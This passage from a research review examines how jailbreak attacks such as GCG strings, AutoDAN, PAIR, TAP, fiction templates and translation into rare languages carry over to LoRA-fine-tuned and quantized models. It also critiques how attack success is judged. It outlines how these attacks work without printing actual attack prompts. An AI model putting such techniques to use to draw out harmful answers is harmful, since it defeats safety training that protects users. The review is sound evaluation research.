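The training data made little difference to how often attacks carried over. For Llama-2 7B, the rate was between 21% and 27% for all five datasets, including the mathematics one.

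Readable prompts kept working after fine-tuning more often than GCG's token strings. Prompts from AutoDAN worked on 59.5% of requests on the starting models and 37.3% on the fine-tuned versions, so about 63% of the successful ones still worked. That share ranged from about a third for Llama-2 7B to 79% for DeepSeek. AutoDAN had succeeded on every request on the original DeepSeek model, so many of its prompts there may have been stronger than they needed to be.

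### Strings from a model's own source

*One Leak Away* also reports that strings carry over better from a model's own starting model than from unrelated ones. In one comparison, strings computed jointly on Llama-2 7B and Vicuna 7B succeeded on 40.2% of requests to fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B, but on 0.6% for fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 13B and 1.4% for those of Llama-3 8B. For six of the seven other starting models, strings computed on the starting model itself succeeded more often on its fine-tuned versions than the joint strings did. The exception was DeepSeek, where its own strings succeeded on 17.2% of requests and the joint strings on 19.0%.

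The joint strings also did better on the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B than strings computed on Llama-2 7B alone (40.2% against 24.4%). A string that has to work on two models probably depends less on the exact weights of either, which would help it keep working after the model is fine-tuned.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from the starting model's internal states which strings would transfer. For Llama-2 7B, it was right about 75% of the time in the deeper layers. They conclude that the starting model already encodes whether a string will transfer. However, they gave the same label to strings that failed on the starting model and strings that worked there but didn't transfer. Unless they removed the strings that failed on the starting model, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise which strings work on that model.

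### What happens with LoRA

*One Leak Away* tested LoRA models only with an attack designed to carry over from the starting model, so it doesn't show how many ordinary GCG strings still work after LoRA training. The attack succeeded on 66 to 85% of requests to models trained on Alpaca with LoRA, and 62 to 83% of requests to models fully fine-tuned on the same data. For all eight starting models, the LoRA rate was equal to the full fine-tuning rate or higher by at most four percentage points. Such small differences could be noise, but they fit the idea that LoRA changes a model less than full fine-tuning does. The LoRA adapters had rank 8, changed only the query and value matrices of the attention layers, and contained about 0.06% as many parameters as the full model.

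Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result in *Snare*. They trained LoRA adapters on three chat models, and attack strings that had worked on the original models then succeeded on none of the requests. The adapters had the same rank and changed the same matrices as those in *One Leak Away*, but they were trained as a defence against such strings. After this training, a search for a harmful string tends to move toward 100 rare "trap tokens", which are meant to lead to harmless answers. If an attack succeeds anyway, a trap token in the prompt identifies it.

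| | *One Leak Away* | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Eight, mostly of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama-3 8B, Vicuna 13B |
| Purpose of training | Ordinary tasks | Resisting attack strings |
| Data | Five benign datasets; Alpaca for LoRA | 100 harmful requests, plus Dolly to preserve general ability |
| Attack strings | A separate search for each of 100 requests | A search over 50 training prompts; number of strings not given |
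| A success requires | A harmful answer from both models | A harmful answer and no trap token in the prompt |

The choice of attack doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies used a version of GCG that drops some of its constraints to improve transfer. In *One Leak Away*, this attack succeeded on 70% of requests on Llama-3 8B and still worked on 29.4% after full fine-tuning; for Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 57% and 35.8%. In Du and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 38% of requests on the original Llama-3 and 89% on the original Qwen2.5, but attack strings from the original models never worked on the adapted ones.

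The rule about trap tokens probably doesn't explain it either. Strings computed on the adapted models themselves drew harmful answers in 91 of 300 attempts, but the rule reduced the reported ASR to zero because all 91 prompts contained trap tokens. Strings computed on the original models are unlikely to contain trap tokens by chance, and none of the GCG strings that Du and colleagues computed on the undefended Qwen2.5 did.

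The adapted Llama-3's rate of zero is most likely due to the purpose of its training. The training used harmful requests followed by random strings with a trap token inserted, and penalized the model if a harmful reply became too likely. This may have taught it to resist strings of this kind in general. Strings computed on the original Llama-3 8B produced harmful answers to 47% of requests on Yi-1.5 9B, an unrelated model, and 20% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The adapted Llama-3 is much closer to the original than either of those models, so a mismatch between the strings and its new weights is unlikely to explain the zero rate alone.

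The adapted models had trained on the 100 requests used in the main tests, but their resistance wasn't limited to those requests. On Llama-3 8B, the defence reduced another string-search attack's success rate on 520 AdvBench requests from 96.92% to 0.19%.

Du and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on the same harmful requests with the same settings, but to give plain refusals. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 29% to 14% on Llama-3 and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna, but on Qwen2.5 it was 61% before and 62% after. Changing a model with a small LoRA update therefore isn't enough by itself to block attacks. Neither study took ordinary GCG strings made for the starting model and tried them on ordinary LoRA models, which is the test that would show how LoRA itself affects these attacks.

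How often attacks carry over can also change greatly while the fine-tuning data stay the same and task performance stays about the same. Another experiment in *One Leak Away* reordered and rescaled the starting model's weights without changing any of its outputs, then fine-tuned it as usual. On fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B, the carried-over attack's success rate fell from 69.6% to 18.2%. Accuracy after mathematics training was 29.3%, compared with 28.3% without the change to the weights.

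The outputs were identical before fine-tuning, so the protection must have arisen during it. Rescaling changes how strongly a training step of a given size affects each layer, so the protected models may have moved further from the starting model or in a different direction. Distance alone doesn't seem to fully explain the protection, because the attack's success stayed about the same when the researchers varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data in ordinary fine-tuning.

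### Transfer between unrelated models

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy tested GCG strings on 13 open models and found that the strings transferred poorly and inconsistently. The paper that introduced GCG had given them a reputation for working on many models. Meade, Patel and Reddy computed their strings on combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, the most successful sources in the original paper. The strings worked to some extent on models such as MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B, but had almost no effect on Llama 2, Gemma or Starling. Two attacks that don't use gradients, AutoDAN and BEAST, gave similar results.

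The measure was the attack success rate (ASR) with the string minus the ASR without it, and negative values were set to zero. Because of the subtraction, the measure doesn't count requests that the model would have answered anyway. Setting negative values to zero can only raise the average, so it can't explain why transfer looked weak.

Strings from Llama-2 7B failed on Llama-2 13B, and strings from the 13B model failed on the 7B. This is consistent with *One Leak Away*, where strings computed partly on Llama-2 7B also failed on the fine-tuned versions of the 13B model. The two Llama models share a name and a developer, but neither began from the other's weights. Strings from a starting model probably work more often on its fine-tuned versions because those versions began from its weights.

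Meade and colleagues tested a harder form of attack than *One Leak Away* did, because each of their strings had to work on 25 requests. Even on Llama-2 13B itself, their strings raised the ASR by an average of only four percentage points. In *One Leak Away*, which used a separate string for each request, GCG succeeded on 24% of requests. The measured vulnerability of the same model can therefore differ greatly depending on whether requests share a string.

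### Preference training and supervised fine-tuning

Of the 13 models Meade and colleagues tested, only the six Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models had received safety training by preference optimisation, such as RLHF or DPO, and all six resisted transferred attacks. Models that had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone were generally easier to attack. New searches for attack strings on these models took fewer steps and produced harmful answers more often, and most of the resulting strings also worked on harmful requests from five other test sets. Meade and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse plain requests but adds little resistance to attack strings.

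This comparison concerns how models first learned to refuse, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning a safety-trained chat model makes it vulnerable. The two groups also differ in their base models, training data and amount of safety testing. One supervised model, OpenChat-3.5, resisted the carried-over strings too. Starling is a version of OpenChat with added preference training, so it may have inherited some of OpenChat's resistance.

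In *One Leak Away*, all eight starting models had already received RLHF or similar training. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary tasks then raised the success of new GCG searches by less than two percentage points on average. This did not make the models as easy to attack as the supervised models that Meade and colleagues describe. When the researchers applied RLHF again after Alpaca training, the attack strings carried over from the starting model became 5 to 13 percentage points less successful on every model. The extra training may have strengthened refusal, or it may have moved the models further from the weights used to compute the strings.

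### The GCG test of SaLoRA

*SaLoRA* modifies LoRA so that training interferes less with refusal. Before training, it runs the model on about 300 harmful requests with safe replies and finds the 32 strongest directions in each layer's output. If the columns of U are those directions, the change in the layer's weights is

C(BA − B₀A₀), where C = I − UUᵀ,

and B₀ and A₀ are the starting values of the trained matrices. Because UᵀC is zero, the update can't add anything to the layer's output along the protected directions. Updates in earlier layers can still change the input that the layer receives, so the protection isn't complete.

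SaLoRA worked well on plain requests. Llama-3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.4% of requests before training. After Alpaca training at rank 16, the rate was 11.7% with ordinary LoRA and 2.9% with SaLoRA. SaLoRA still allowed the model to learn. In a separate experiment on Llama-2 7B, average accuracy on eight commonsense tests was 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA.

In the GCG test on versions of Llama-3.1 8B, the SaLoRA model gave harmful answers about as rarely as the original model. The researchers computed the 128-token attack string on Vicuna and Llama-2. Llama-3.1 isn't a fine-tuned version of either, so the test measured transfer between unrelated models.

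The string may have had little effect on those results. When *One Leak Away* used strings from a similar pair of models on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3 8B, the strings succeeded on only 1.4% of requests. If the SaLoRA string was about as weak, the test mostly repeated the comparison on plain requests, where SaLoRA had already done better.

A string computed on Llama-3.1 itself would be a harder test for SaLoRA. SaLoRA keeps the model's refusal mechanism close to the original, so it could also preserve the weaknesses that the string exploits. The string might then still work more often after SaLoRA training than after ordinary LoRA training, even though the SaLoRA model refuses more harmful requests that have no string attached.

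## Black-box prompt attacks on fine-tuned and quantized models

Keeping a fine-tuned model's weights private doesn't prevent prompt attacks, which need only ordinary text. Many people run fine-tuned models at reduced numerical precision to save memory, and this may change how well the models refuse harmful requests.

### What the attacks exploit

A fixed template places a harmful request inside prewritten text, such as a fictional scene or a persona with no rules. The attacker can reuse the same template for every request and model. Templates exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse harmful ones.

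Translation and encoding attacks rewrite a harmful request in a form that the model can process but that was rare in its safety training, such as Zulu or a cipher. They work only if the model is competent enough in that form to give a useful answer. A model that is poor at Zulu may look safe in Zulu only because its answers make no sense.

Automated rewriting uses a second language model as the attacker. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attacking model writes a disguised request, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacking model then uses the answer and the score to revise the prompt and tries again. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes three strategies for PAIR's attacking model: role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority. PAIR found jailbreaks for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Gemini-Pro, often in a few queries, but was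 less successful against Llama-2 and Claude 1 and 2.

*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) describes TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) as an extension of PAIR that uses a tree-structured search. The attacking model writes several variants of each prompt, drops those that stray from the original request, and develops the most promising of the rest.

### Why fine-tuning might affect them differently

Fine-tuning on instructions can make a model more likely to follow them, which should help jailbreak templates most, since a template is a set of instructions. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can restrict the model's style. A model that has learned to reply only with database queries may answer a fictional scene with a database query, which a judge would count as harmless even though the model hasn't refused. PAIR and TAP can partly get around this, because the attacking model receives the useless answer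 and rephrases its request.

Fine-tuning could make translation attacks stronger or weaker. If the training data is all in English, the model may refuse harmful requests less reliably in other languages, and English tests would not detect the change. If the data improves the model's command of another language but includes no refusals in that language, the model may begin to give usable answers to harmful requests that it used to misunderstand.

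Automated attacks also make many attempts at each request, which changes how a loss of safety appears in the results. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, an attack with n attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, 20 attempts give an attack success rate (ASR) of 64% when p is 5%, 88% when p is 10%, and 99% when p is 20%. Fine-tuning that doubles p from 5% to 10% would therefore raise the ASR of a template used once by five percentage points, and that of a 20-attempt attack by 24. Real attempts aren't independent, because the attacking model learns from earlier ones, so the effect may be smaller or larger than this. The ASR of an automated attack is sensitive to small changes in a fairly safe model but insensitive to further changes in a weak one, where it is already close to 100%.

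### Public fine-tuned models under TAP

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of fine-tuned models against an automated attack in *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*. They downloaded public chat models and fine-tuned versions of them, then ran TAP on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o as both the attacking model and the judge. The table gives ASRs for the three model families in which the original model's ASR left room for an increase.

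| Original model | ASR | Fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 64% | Hermes-3 100%, LongWriter 100% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 62% | Hermes-2-Pro 100%, Hermes-2-Theta 100%, Dolphin 100%, SQLCoder 68% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 48% | CodeLlama 60%, SQLCoder-2 98% |

The original Qwen2, Mistral and MPT models were already at 98 to 100%, so they say nothing about fine-tuning.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models much easier to jailbreak. Most of the fine-tuned models they downloaded were easier to jailbreak, but the comparison can't show why. They didn't train the models themselves and don't say whether the developers used LoRA, full fine-tuning or something else. They list CodeLlama as derived from Llama-2 7B, not from the chat version in the table, so it may never have had the chat version's safety training. The developers of the general-purpose models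 may also have wanted fewer refusals.

The Llama-3 version of SQLCoder, which writes database queries, gained only six points, or three requests out of 50. Its narrow purpose may have preserved the model's refusals or made its answers less useful to an attacker. Testing this and the other models with plain requests would have helped explain the results.

The paper reports three runs for each model but doesn't explain how it combined them. Every ASR is a multiple of 2%, as it would be for a single run on 50 requests. Averages over three runs would usually fall between those multiples. The authors work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails (filters that screen prompts and answers). In the paper, the company's guardrails cut TAP's ASR to zero on all 26 models tested.

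### Fixed instructions after mathematics and programming training

In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) fine-tuned the models themselves, so there is no doubt about where the models came from. They trained Llama-2 base and chat models on mathematics and, separately, on programming. Each test prompt began with one of five fixed instructions to set morality aside, then briefly described an immoral act and asked whether it was wrong. The table gives the share of immoral acts that the models labelled "not wrong", averaged over the five instructions.

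| Llama-2 model | Before | After mathematics | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 10.2% | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| 7B chat | 45.1% | 99.4% | 89.9% |
| 13B base | 22.3% | 31.1% | 42.2% |
| 13B chat | 38.3% | 90.1% | 84.1% |

Training data unrelated to morality produced these large changes, but the changes don't measure how often a model gives harmful answers. A model that labels an act "not wrong" because the prompt told it to hasn't given out dangerous information, and it might still refuse to explain how to commit a crime.

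Asante and colleagues attribute the chat models' higher starting rates to instruction tuning, which makes them more likely to follow malicious instructions. Following instructions more readily could also explain the rise after fine-tuning. But a model that had simply acquired a habit of answering "not wrong" would also score close to 100%. The paper reports neither the fine-tuned models' rates without the jailbreak instructions nor their rates on harmless acts, either of which would help distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't specify whether the training used LoRA or changed all the weights.

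Most of *Decomposed Trust* is about low-rank compression, which is easy to confuse with LoRA. Compression replaces a weight matrix with a low-rank approximation and throws the rest away, while LoRA keeps the whole matrix and adds a low-rank change. Asante and colleagues explain why compression might damage refusal. Suppose a layer has to produce a refusal signal v, which is a sum of pieces λₖuₖ along the layer's output directions uₖ. If compression keeps only the strongest r′ directions, the layer can't produce the rest of the signal, and the squared error is

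Σ λₖ², summed over k > r′.

LoRA discards no directions, so this argument doesn't apply to it. In the experiments, compression at the 50% setting cut a 13-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on ordinary moral questions from 53% to about 13%. Asante and colleagues didn't test the compressed models with the jailbreak instructions.

### Translated requests

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to use LoRA to make models safer in many languages. They sent 28,190 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, which rarely gave harmful answers, and trained three smaller chat models to imitate its replies. They tested the models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as safe, unsafe or invalid.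 The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| Model | Before | Main LoRA run | Average of repeated runs | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% (5 runs) | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% (5 runs) | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 12.4% (4 runs) | 5.9% |

Training on a safe model's replies made Gemma about four times as likely to give an unsafe answer. Repeating the training with different random seeds showed that the increases for Gemma and Qwen weren't accidents of one run, but Llama's was. The paper prints an average unsafe-answer rate of 12.73% for Llama, but the four runs it lists average 12.37%, just under the starting model's rate. Llama still gave fewer safe answers in three of the four runs, because more of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent.

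LoRA itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Full fine-tuning of Gemma, at a tenth of the learning rate, gave 19.8% unsafe answers, almost exactly the average of the LoRA runs. The rate also rose in larger models, from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2 13B Chat, from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call boundary refusals, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject at length while staying within its rules. Another model classified 33% of the replies as boundary refusals and 57% as simple refusals. A small model might copy the willingness to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. Training on the simple refusals alone made Qwen and Llama safer than they were before training, and roughly halved Gemma's unsafe rate compared with the main run.

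However, that experiment also removed the 10% of replies that were neither boundary refusals nor simple refusals, including any that complied with the harmful request or made no sense. Keeping only simple refusals cut the training set by 43%, so the improvement could come partly from removing bad examples or from training less. A fairer test would remove an equal number of replies at random. In the main runs, all three models also lost five to eight percentage points on school mathematics, so the training damaged other abilities as well as refusal.

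Results by language only partly fit the idea that refusal weakens in languages missing from the training data. Six of MultiJail's languages were missing from the training prompts, including Swahili and Javanese, which models usually handle poorly. After training, Qwen gave fewer invalid answers in these two languages, but its unsafe answers rose by about as much, because it had become more fluent and therefore more useful to an attacker. Llama's unsafe answers fell by about three points in the same two languages, and in Javanese many of its formerly invalid answers became safe ones. Gemma got worse everywhere, including in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, where its unsafe rate rose from 2.9% to 16.9% even though Chinese was in the training data.

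A LoRA model can also appear safe in one language but remain vulnerable to jailbreaks in another. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. They then added a second LoRA adapter to restore refusal. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe.

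| Test | After harmful training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak templates collected online | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Requests translated into Zulu | 66.8% | 61.5% |

The repair looks complete on plain requests, but it barely reduced the success of the two black-box attacks, possibly because the repair adapter works only when a filter flags a prompt as malicious. The filter compares the model's internal state with its states on known harmful and harmless prompts, and a disguised or translated request may not resemble the harmful ones. The adapter might do better if it were always on, but Zhang, Yuan and colleagues don't report testing this against these attacks.

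The 66.8% does not show that fine-tuning weakened the model. The paper gives no Zulu figure for the original Llama-3.1, which may have been nearly as vulnerable, and the three tests probably used different sets of requests.

### What lower precision does by itself

Quantization stores each weight as one of a small number of allowed values. In the simplest version, which Kumar and colleagues describe, a weight x becomes the integer

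round(S · x / max|x|),

where max|x| is the largest weight in the group and S sets how many levels there are. If the largest weight is 0.7, then 4-bit storage with S = 7 puts the allowed values 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3. With 8 bits and S = 127, the values are only 0.0055 apart. With 2 bits and S = 1, only −0.7, 0 and 0.7 remain. Rounding changes nearly every weight a little and follows no training objective, so it differs from a LoRA update, which pushes the model in a few chosen directions.

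Kumar and colleagues ran TAP on quantized versions of their three Llama models.

| Model | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 64% | 38% | 42% | 86% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 62% | 44% | 50% | 96% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 48% | 60% | 50% | 90% |

The increases at 2 bits are large and appear in all three models. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that moderate quantization makes models more resistant, which holds for two of the three, but the 8-bit results are a reason to doubt this. Rounding to 8 bits barely alters the weights, so a fall of 26 points in one model and a rise of 12 in another are hard to explain by precision. The quantized models were in a file format that people usually run with different software, so a different prompt format or sampling setting could have changed the results. TAP also writes new prompts on every run, which could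 have changed them too.

Other studies disagree on whether quantization makes models more or less vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Compressed but Compromised* reports that quantization down to 4 bits increased resistance, as did removing 10 to 30% of the weights. *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence for quantized models, calls them especially vulnerable, arguing that rounding makes it harder for them to recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar wording.

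Part of the disagreement may come from how the rounding is done. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested Qwen3-4B on 300 harmful requests with no jailbreak added. The original model complied with 14.7%. The rate was 13.3% at 8 bits, 19.0% with ordinary 4-bit rounding, and 11.0% with AWQ, a 4-bit method that more carefully rounds the weights with the most influence on the model's signals. So one 4-bit version complied more often than the original, and the other less often. The gap between the original and ordinary 4-bit rounding is only 13 answers and could be chance, but the 4-bit model was also more compliant in a second test on 426 requests with a different judge (44.1% against 35.9%).

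Not all of this compliance is useful to an attacker. Compliance in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose from 56.7% to 77.6% under ordinary 4-bit rounding, but 42% of its answers were repetitive and incoherent, up from 3%. In one example from Agnihotri and colleagues, the model was asked for an insult but kept repeating the same word without producing one. A judge may count such an answer as compliance because it contains no refusal.

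They also used gradients to look for a string that would make the original Qwen3-4B refuse and the 4-bit version answer. The string widened the gap between the two versions from 8 to 35 points when measured by counting refusal phrases, but only from 8 to 14 points when a judge read the answers for harmful content. The smaller increase came mostly from the original model refusing more often. The 4-bit model mainly began more answers agreeably without going on to provide the harmful content.

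### Separating the two changes in QLoRA

Comparing a QLoRA model with an ordinary LoRA model measures the effect of rounding, but only in the presence of an adapter. To separate that effect from the adapter's, an experimenter needs four versions of the model:

| | No adapter | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Starting model | LoRA |
| 4-bit | Quantized only | QLoRA |

If Y is the ASR of each version, the adapter changes ASR by Y(LoRA) − Y(start) at full precision and by Y(QLoRA) − Y(quantized) at 4 bits. The difference between these two changes is the interaction, which is zero if the effects of rounding and the adapter are additive.

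The effects of fine-tuning and quantization might not simply add up, because an adapter can correct some of the rounding error. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes methods such as LoftQ, which chooses the rounded weights and the adapter's starting values together so that their sum stays close to the original weights. Ordinary QLoRA doesn't initialize the adapter this way, though training may still correct errors that hurt performance on the task.

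The order of the steps also matters, because rounding the weights after merging in a LoRA adapter trained at full precision can erase part of the training. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight that training moves from 0.26 to 0.27 ends up unchanged, since both values round to 0.3. The erased part might include damage to refusal or a safety improvement.

In *AQUA-LLM*, Gungor, Sood and colleagues (2025) tested all four versions of six small models. They trained the adapters separately on two datasets of multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, then attacked the models with disguised requests for help with cybercrime. They call these attacks prompt injection, but the attacker is a user trying to get a harmful answer. The table gives ASRs averaged over the six models.

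| Training data | Starting model | Quantized only | LoRA | 4-bit with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric (850 questions) | 52.3% | 77.9% | 76.3% | 71.6% |
| CyberBench (116 questions) | 52.3% | 77.9% | 84.1% | 64.6% |

Rounding alone and LoRA alone each raised the ASR by at least 24 points, but the two together raised it by less than either did alone. On CyberMetric, the adapter raised the ASR by 24 points at full precision and lowered it by about six at 4 bits, an interaction of −30 points. On CyberBench, the interaction was −45 points. A ceiling at 100% can't explain this pattern, because it could make the combined effect smaller than the sum of the two separate effects but not smaller than either one.

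Gungor and colleagues suggest that combining quantization with fine-tuning regularises the model and makes it more robust, but the study's design leaves simpler explanations open. GPT-3.5 wrote a new set of 50 or 100 attack prompts for each version of each model, so some versions may have faced prompts that were easier to refuse. The LoRA and 4-bit adapters may also have covered different parts of the network, and there is no sign of repeated training runs. Merging the adapter into the 4-bit weights could have erased some of its effect, but that wouldn't explain the 65% ASR, because it would move the ASR back towards the quantized model's 78%.

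Running the same four versions on one fixed set of prompts would answer the question for templates. Automated attacks such as PAIR and TAP write new prompts for every target, so the experimenter can instead keep the requests, the attacking model, the judge and the number of attempts the same, and repeat the attack to see how much its results vary.

Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, trained LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B Chat and on a 4-bit version of it, using 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate (ASR) was 89.4% for the full-precision model and 83.7% for the quantized one, so lower precision didn't make harmful fine-tuning worse in this case. The comparison doesn't include either model without an adapter, so it can't show how much of each rate comes from the training. Both rates are also close to 100%, which leaves little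 room for precision to matter.

Le also cites an evaluation of 66 quantized models by Kharinaev and colleagues (2025), in which QLoRA performed particularly badly on safety, sometimes worse than models with no safety restrictions. The paper presents this as a risk of aggressive quantization, but the adapter's training could have caused it. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, which did include ordinary LoRA, QLoRA did slightly less harm than LoRA on average.

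Taleef Tamsal planned a master's thesis at Purdue University Fort Wayne, *PEFT and Jailbreak Robustness*, on how LoRA, QLoRA and quantization together affect resistance to black-box jailbreaks.

Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, can also differ unintentionally between versions. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models at every combination of three precision levels and six temperatures to see whether precision and temperature amplify each other's effect on safety. The same kind of design would work for precision and adapters, with temperature held constant.

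## What attack success rates leave out

Two models can be equally easy to jailbreak and still get different attack success rates, because judges make mistakes, attacks differ in how much computing and how many attempts they use, and models answer some harmful requests without any attack. An error that adds the same amount to the rate before and after fine-tuning cancels out when researchers measure the change. Errors that fine-tuning alters are more serious, especially if it alters them more for one kind of attack than for another, because they can look like a real difference between gradient attacks and prompt attacks.

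### Judge errors that change with the model

Let α be the true ASR. A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful by mistake. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the measured ASR will on average be

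TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose the true ASR is 30% both before and after fine-tuning, and the judge catches every harmful answer. Suppose also that the fine-tuned model writes in a different style, which raises the judge's false-positive rate from 5% to 15%. The measured ASR then rises from 33.5% to 40.5%, although the model is no easier to attack.

The same error can create a false difference between attack types, because only failed attacks can produce false positives. If a gradient attack truly succeeds on 70% of requests and a prompt attack on 10%, a 10-point rise in the false-positive rate adds three points to the gradient attack's ASR and nine to the prompt attack's. Fine-tuning would seem to have helped the prompt attack three times as much.

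Someone who knew both error rates could work back to the true ASR:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The judge's error rates would have to come from human labels on each model's answers under each attack. Its overall accuracy is not enough. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

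LoRA training can inflate attack success rates by teaching a model to give useless replies that a safety classifier marks as unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models with LoRA and tested them on 1,840 plain harmful requests. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 marked as unsafe rose from 27% to 49% for Qwen3-4B and from 7% to 36% for Qwen3-8B. But the models had learned to reply with a single letter, even to harmful requests, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe.

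Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, where the judge's error might also depend on the attack. Such a model might still answer a fictional template with a single letter, but respond in ordinary sentences when a GCG string forces it to begin by agreeing. The judge would then overstate the template's success more than GCG's.

### How far judges agree with people

Researchers have known since at least 2024 that common judges overstate success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic, which had a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They then had five people rate 1,361 answers to jailbreak prompts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Compared with these ratings, judging answers by searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48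 too high on average. The GPT-4 judge that Qi and colleagues used scored answers 0.21 too high on average, though Qi and colleagues counted only its top score as harmful, which should reduce the error.

Souly and colleagues' own judge, StrongREJECT, first checks whether the model refused. If the model did not refuse, the judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, then averages the two ratings. It overrated the answers by only 0.01.

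The older judges were inaccurate partly because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model with no safety training, which would have complied anyway, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in other models tended to lower the quality of the answers. A judge that checks only for refusals will therefore overstate the success of some attacks much more than others.

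Later checks of StrongREJECT differ on how reliable it is. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. StrongREJECT's verdicts matched the human labels on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other, second only to JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 answers that a version of StrongREJECT had marked as harmful. People rated 5,205 of them harmless, according to the paper's counts, although the percentages printed beside those counts are swapped. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset. These results conflict with Mu's less than they seem to, because the sample included only answers that one judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the obvious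 refusals that judges get right.

Judge accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack, which is more worrying for comparisons between attacks. On plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the pattern differed for other attacks. If judge accuracy differs in the same way between a fine-tuned model and its starting model, judge error alone could make fine-tuning appear to change vulnerability to some attacks more than others.

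The choice of judge can determine whether a gradient attack or a prompt attack has the higher attack success rate (ASR). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time. They judged the answers with a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. The table gives ASRs for five of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

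| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (a fiction template) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| None (plain requests) | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

PAIR leads GCG by 25 points with either of the first two judges but trails it by six points with the third, and translation drops from first place to last. In 31 of the 50 final answers from Vicuna that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English, so the answer contained no refusal phrase.

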